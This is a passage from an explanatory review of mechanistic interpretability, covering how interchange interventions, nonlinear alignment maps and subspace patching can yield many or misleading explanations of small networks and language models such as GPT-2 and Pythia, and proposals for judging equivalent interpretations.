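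Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The table is safe to use for predicting the network's answers to inputs between −1 and 1, but not for controlling the network by changing e, because the table predicts that this will have no effect. Similarly, developers who want to check that a language model carries out an intermediate calculation, or to block one, need to know whether the step exists, even if a description without it has predicted every answer so far.

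## Can a network have one correct higher-level description?

Interventions can distinguish descriptions that predict the same answers, but in networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate, many incompatible descriptions usually remain after the interventions.

### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a given behaviour. They take the idea from statistics, where a model is *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions together allow only one set of parameters.

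Méloux and colleagues' main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

The researchers first ran every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections as a separate network. Of these subsets, called circuits, 85 computed XOR correctly on every input. The researchers then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. A labelling is valid if each neuron's gate, applied to the values of the neurons that feed into it, always gives that neuron's value. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each.

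Researchers started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. They then searched a network trained on XOR for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. In another network trained on XOR, they tried 56 formulas and found matches for four. The interventions therefore ruled out most of the candidates but left more than one.

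The labellings disagree less than their number suggests. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings for one circuit in the second network. In half of them, one first-layer neuron stands for "at most one input is 1" and another for "neither input is 1". The second can't be true while the first is false. Some labellings say that a neuron in the next layer computes the OR of these two, and others say that it copies the first. These labels differ only for the combination that never occurs in a normal run. An interchange intervention could show which label is right by producing that combination, with the first neuron's value taken from a run on (1, 1) and the second's from a run on (0, 0).

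Without differences of this kind, the 24 labellings reduce to six, which differ only in their thresholds. Each first-layer neuron in this circuit is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when one is, and most active when neither is. A label with only two values has to merge the middle case with one of the others. Describing the neuron as a count of the 1s would avoid the choice, but the search allowed only logic gates.

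Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR alone, and all 85 can do so without contradiction. They are competing explanations only if each is supposed to be how the intact network gets its answer, which is what researchers usually mean by "the circuit" for a task.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

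Networks had fewer explanations when they had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. This suggests that networks with more tasks have fewer possible explanations, which would make language models easier to explain. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough map

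Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to a group of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the alignment map can first transform a layer's activations by any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then perfectly matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts.
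2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one, if we ignore rounding.

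The proof works by letting the map do the algorithm's job. Since every input has its own activations, the map can give each input a number and write that number into every coordinate of the transformed layer. With two coordinates, it would look like this:

```
run on input 1:                               (1, 1)
run on input 3:                               (3, 3)
input 1, with the first number from input 3:  (3, 1)
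```

Suppose the first coordinate is meant to hold one of the algorithm's variables. A 3 in that coordinate identifies the input, which determines the variable's value. In an ordinary run, the two numbers agree, so the map turns them back into the original activations and the network gives its usual, correct answer.

A swap creates a pair such as (3, 1), which no ordinary run produces. The map can turn this pair into any activations not already in use, so we can choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, even if the network never calculates the variable.

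Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to identify indirect objects. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. On models with random weights, the maps reached 100% accuracy on test sentences.

This result goes beyond the theorem, because a random model can't do the task and so fails the fifth condition. Comparing the algorithm's answers with the model's ordinary answers would have exposed the mismatch at once. The random models probably preserve enough information about each sentence for the map to learn the task itself. However, the learned maps were not fully general, since their accuracy was low on test sentences with names not seen in training.

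Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever someone can pair its states with the program's states in the right order, because by that standard almost anything runs almost any program. For example, suppose a rock warms up and passes through states r1, r2 and r3, while a program switches from "on" to "off" and back to "on". If we call r1 and r3 "on" and r2 "off", the rock runs the program by that standard.

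According to Geiger and colleagues, philosophers responded by asking for more than a matching sequence. David Chalmers, for example, required the system to have separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the program do. The rock fails this test because its states are not made up of such parts. But the networks in Sutter and colleagues' theorem pass, since each variable has its own coordinate and every swap has the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

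### The trouble with allowing only linear maps

Researchers can block this construction by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. Linear maps also gave more believable results in the experiments. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate throughout, even before training.

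Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the linear map shows what the model has learned, but they say they can't justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may learn some of the task too.

Researchers who adopt the restriction also assume how the network stores its variables, which is something they want to find out. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols nonlinearly. A vector's direction indicates the symbol, and its rough size indicates the symbol's position. A linear map could miss variables stored like this. Geiger and colleagues know of no nonlinear variable of this kind in a pretrained language model, so the restriction may do little harm there.

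Sutter and colleagues call this choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They found it in a small network that had learned to compare the relations within two pairs of objects. In the third layer, linear maps matched the obvious algorithm much less closely than in earlier layers, but nonlinear maps still matched it almost perfectly. Accuracy alone can't show whether the third layer stores the comparisons nonlinearly or the map recomputes them from whatever information remains.

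Researchers who train probes have faced the same question for years, since a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network never uses. They never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear.

Even then, more than one algorithm may fit the network. In the XOR network's 159 matches, each step of the algorithm corresponded to a group of neurons, so the matches did not depend on nonlinear maps or even on rotations.

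### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A linear map can also give a false result if researchers choose it for its effects. *Distributed alignment search* trains a direction in activation space so that patching along it changes the network's answers as a proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the trained direction can work through a normally dormant pathway.

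Patching along a direction changes an activation only in that direction:

```
patched b = b + (v · a − v · b) v

b = the activation on the current input
a = the activation on the other input
v = the direction, with length 1
```

Suppose a is (1, 0) and b is (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 on all ordinary inputs. If v is (0.71, 0.71), it combines the two. The difference between v · a and v · b is 1.41, so the patch adds (1, 1) to b:

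| Patch | Result | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along v | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the first coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

Only the patch along v has an effect. As in the example with Ann and Bob, a difference in an unused coordinate activates a dormant coordinate. The last three rows list the experiments that would have revealed the problem.

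Makelov and colleagues ran these experiments on GPT-2 small. They trained directions to carry information about whether the repeated name in the indirect-object task comes first or second. Each patch took its values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

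| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction, minus its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the unused part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, the trained direction had a substantial effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Patching the whole MLP activation even slightly increased the right name's lead. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. There, the part removed was the one that the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the end, don't read in their queries.

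Makelov and colleagues had further evidence for the direction in the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads, which earlier research identified as the source of the position signal, write along it, and their outputs clearly distinguish the two orders on ordinary sentences. Information from earlier layers can bypass an MLP, but it must pass through the residual stream, so it can't bypass the patched activation there. The researchers recommend searching for directions at such bottlenecks and never relying on the final answer alone.

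They expect dormant pathways to be common. An MLP that plays no part in a task often sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Its hidden layer is wider than the stream, so it usually has some directions that carry the communicated information without affecting the output, and others that could affect the output but normally don't vary with that information. Even when they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction that strongly changed the answer.

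The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, while patching the whole MLP activation made almost no difference. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that did not seem to store it.

It is less clear what these results show about how the network should be described. A longer version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), offers another description of the two-coordinate example, using the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead of an unused coordinate and a dormant one. The activations along both directions differ between the two inputs and affect later layers, but their effects always cancel. The patch has an effect because it changes the activation along only one of these directions.

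Both accounts correctly predict every row of the first table, since they describe the same numbers. The first account seems better because it doesn't need two signals that cancel perfectly, but that is a judgement about simplicity.

The direction in the residual stream raises a smaller problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along it had a larger effect (140.7%) than replacing the whole activation (123.6%). So the patch may overstate how much information normally contributes to the answer, even when a trained direction carries the right information.

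### Accepting the theorem, and asking for predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because researchers can use the map to control the network. But they say that not every such match is a good explanation. They think it would be hard to ask for more than a match if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one moment. In practice, we also want to know how the network will handle new inputs and how further training will change it.

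Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Likewise, new inputs to a network must produce the right values in the parts that the map picks out. The map in the theorem's proof gives no reason to expect this, because it assigns a separate number to every input.

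This requirement helps with the dilemma because researchers can test both linear and nonlinear maps on new cases. The maps for random Pythia models failed when the names changed, but the linear directions that Huang and colleagues found in Llama helped predict its mistakes on unfamiliar prompts.

But the result depends on which cases count as new. The maps for random models scored 100% on unseen sentences, as long as the names in them had appeared before. Geiger and colleagues suggest that good maps will use variables "native" to how the system works, but they don't define "native" precisely, and they expect the right restrictions to vary with the system and the task. Two algorithms could also predict new cases equally well, so using the proposal to reject bad explanations may still leave several good ones.

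Some researchers see no need for a single explanation. After Makelov and colleagues criticized distributed alignment search, Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues think stating the purpose of an explanation settles this dispute. They also point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

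The comparison with physics works only for explanations that agree about the result of anything we might want to do. In the two-coordinate example they do, so choosing between them has no practical consequences. But someone who takes the MLP direction in GPT-2 to be the model's normal source of information about name order would wrongly expect patching the whole MLP to work too.

### When two descriptions count as one

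If some explanations differ only in wording, researchers need a way to tell which ones differ in substance. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this principle to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

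For their test, *Congruity*, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then measure resemblance by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants, giving a score close to 1. If each network always resembles its own variants more, the score is 0.

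Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, and two count to detect duplicates. They produced 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore also reflects how different two algorithms are.

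Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters also counted as equivalent to one with 2.8 billion under the test. If that is right, researchers could study the small model to learn how the large one does this task. Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why two of the Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected.

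The variants of these language models were made by altering components that the earlier studies had left out of the circuit. The test therefore depends on those studies having found everything that matters, but Méloux and colleagues showed that more than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour.

Whether two interpretations are equivalent also depends on the level of detail and on which alignment maps researchers allow. If they allow every map, then under the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, so even sorting and counting would be the same interpretation. Sun and Toneva avoid this by restricting the maps and comparing activations linearly, but they suspect that linear comparisons will miss similarities between networks with more complex representations.
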